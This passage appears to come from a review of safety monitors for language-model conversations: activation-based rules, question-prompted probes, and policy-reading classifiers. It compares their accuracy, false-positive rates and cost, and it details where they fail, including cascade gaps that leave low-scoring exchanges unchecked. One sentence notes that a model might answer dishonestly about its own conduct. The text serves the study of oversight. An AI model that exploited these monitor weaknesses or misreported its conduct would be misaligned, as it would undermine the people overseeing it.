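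Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine categories on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using synthetic conversations. Each category had 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained on the activations of each whole category. In the main results, the rules' false positive rate on the related conversations averaged below 1%, against 7% for the category classifier. For phishing, the rate was 0% for the rules and 35% for the classifier. These figures may overstate the rules' accuracy, because another comparison in the paper, using the same kind of activations, gives a false positive rate of 14% for e-commerce scams.

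The rules did less well on ordinary conversations. They flagged 8.8% of the chats from UltraChat, a public collection, while the category classifier flagged about 3%. On everyday dialogues from DialogueSum, the rules flagged 0.8% and the classifier about 0%. A monitor that interrupted 8.8% of chats would be unusable, so the low rates on related subjects aren't enough to show that the rules are ready for deployment.

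Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes elements and rules from a description of a category. On outside datasets, the detection rates of these rules ranged from 76% for phishing guidance to 98% for homophobic content. The reported results don't include false positive rates. Running the detector added about 0.6% to the model's time per token.

#### Where the rules fail

A rule can only use elements the network has learned. None of the 23 elements separates source code from binaries, so a developer could not have made Anthropic's change to its cyber policy by editing a rule. The developer would first have had to generate examples for new elements, record activations and retrain the network. It is also difficult to choose elements broad enough to reuse but narrow enough to be precise. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that very narrow elements made rules unwieldy, while very broad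 ones brought back the false positives they were trying to avoid.

Errors in detecting elements can also compound. If a rule requires three elements and the network detects each 90% of the time, the rule catches only 73% of cases when the errors are independent. If a rule accepts any of eight elements, their false detections add up, like the false alarms of several separate probes. The rule for romance scams combines both patterns, since it requires emotional engagement, any of eight instructions or payment methods, and either trust-building or posing as a human.

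The rules also don't record how elements are related. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem and later asks how to reset a password, and the model tells them to click a button. The conversation contains "create content" and "click", so the phishing rule fires even though the two are unrelated. A shorter window would help, but it could miss a scam that develops over many messages.

Some harmful and harmless acts contain the same elements. The elections rule is meant to catch propaganda, but it flags any created content about electoral politics, which would include a neutral guide to registering to vote. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when it classified the text using the definitions behind the rules, and none when it classified the text without those definitions. Similarly, no rule about an email's contents can separate a criminal's phishing email from an identical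 one that a company sends to train its staff.

### Asking the model about the category

A developer can also put a description of the category into the monitored model's input. Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They hypothesize that the question makes the model gather information about the category from the whole passage into that activation.

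Tillman and Mossing compared this with three alternatives on a version of GPT-4o. The first was a plain probe that read the last token without any question. The second used the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No", with no probe. The third was a probe trained on features from a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers train the autoencoder without labels to reconstruct the original activation from those features, and hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable idea. This one had about 512,000 features, of which around 64 were active for each token. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value across the passage and trained the probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between positive and negative examples.

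Their tests covered harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes that followed a question generally needed the least training data. With plenty of data, probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well, and every type of probe could beat the model's direct answer. Combining a question with sparse autoencoder features added little. When the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, the probes that followed a question generalized relatively well, while those on sparse autoencoder features did worse than plain probes.

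Because these probes need few examples, they should be easier to retrain after a policy change, although Tillman and Mossing did not test that. Rewriting the question isn't enough, since the probe's weights still come from the old labels. Until new labels are ready, the developer could use the model's yes-or-no answer to the new question, which needs no labels.

The extra computation depends on where the question goes. If it comes before the passage, the model has to process the passage again for every category. If it comes only at the end, the model can process the passage once for all the categories, then a short question for each. Tillman and Mossing found this placement almost as effective. They did not compare their probes with a classifier fine-tuned for the task, but mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods. They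 also warn that a model might answer dishonestly about its own conduct, and that the question itself could prompt it to do so.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier that reads the whole policy each time it runs can apply a new definition as soon as somebody writes it. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a written policy and content to classify, reasons about them in text, and returns a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where explained labels matter more than speed.

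OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests both models with several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for the company's internal version. This is a strict measure, since with five policies a model that got each label right 86% of the time would score only about 47% if its errors were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better.

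The other disadvantage of a policy reader is the extra computation it needs to process the policy as well as the exchange and then write out its reasoning. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model were competitive with text monitors at detecting harmful responses and added much less computation. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes, the smallest with 5,377 parameters, beat language models that it estimated to have around 8 billion parameters. The language models had not been trained on that kind of data, and their instructions were only lightly optimised, so this comparison favours the probes. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its internal policy reader should assess.

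Other policy readers include DynaGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which *RePolicy* (2026) uses for comparison. A model given an unfamiliar policy may not apply it correctly. On *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for this task, GPT-5.5 did best overall but averaged only 54.2% on the main score. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model averaged 23.6% when given a whole policy and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. Nearly all the models did worst on policies with an unfamiliar structure. Judging rules separately helps the smaller models, but a 20-rule policy would then take 20 runs per exchange.

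Policy readers also tend to fall back on what they learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) tested models on policies that reversed the usual label. When a policy prohibited something normally allowed, the models caught it only 38% to 57% of the time. They did better, at 68% to 76%, when a policy allowed something normally prohibited. A developer who adds a prohibition should therefore test it with particular care.

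*LPG* (2026) tested whether models rely on the specific rule that an exchange breaks by deleting only that rule from the policy, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to enforce user-written policies, did so in only 36%. In the remaining cases it kept flagging exchanges that no longer broke any rule, much as an old probe would. Training on more policies may not solve this. *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to a small classifier's training data and raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with similar policies, but gained little on two others.

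If a developer puts a policy reader behind a probe in a cascade, it is easier to permit something the old policy prohibited than to prohibit something to which the probe gives low scores. To permit something, the developer only has to edit the policy text. The probe will still send those exchanges to the policy reader, which can let them through. Editing the text has no effect on exchanges with low scores, because they never reach the policy reader. To prohibit those, the developer has to retrain the probe and, if the new prohibition can't wait, send all traffic to the policy reader in the meantime.
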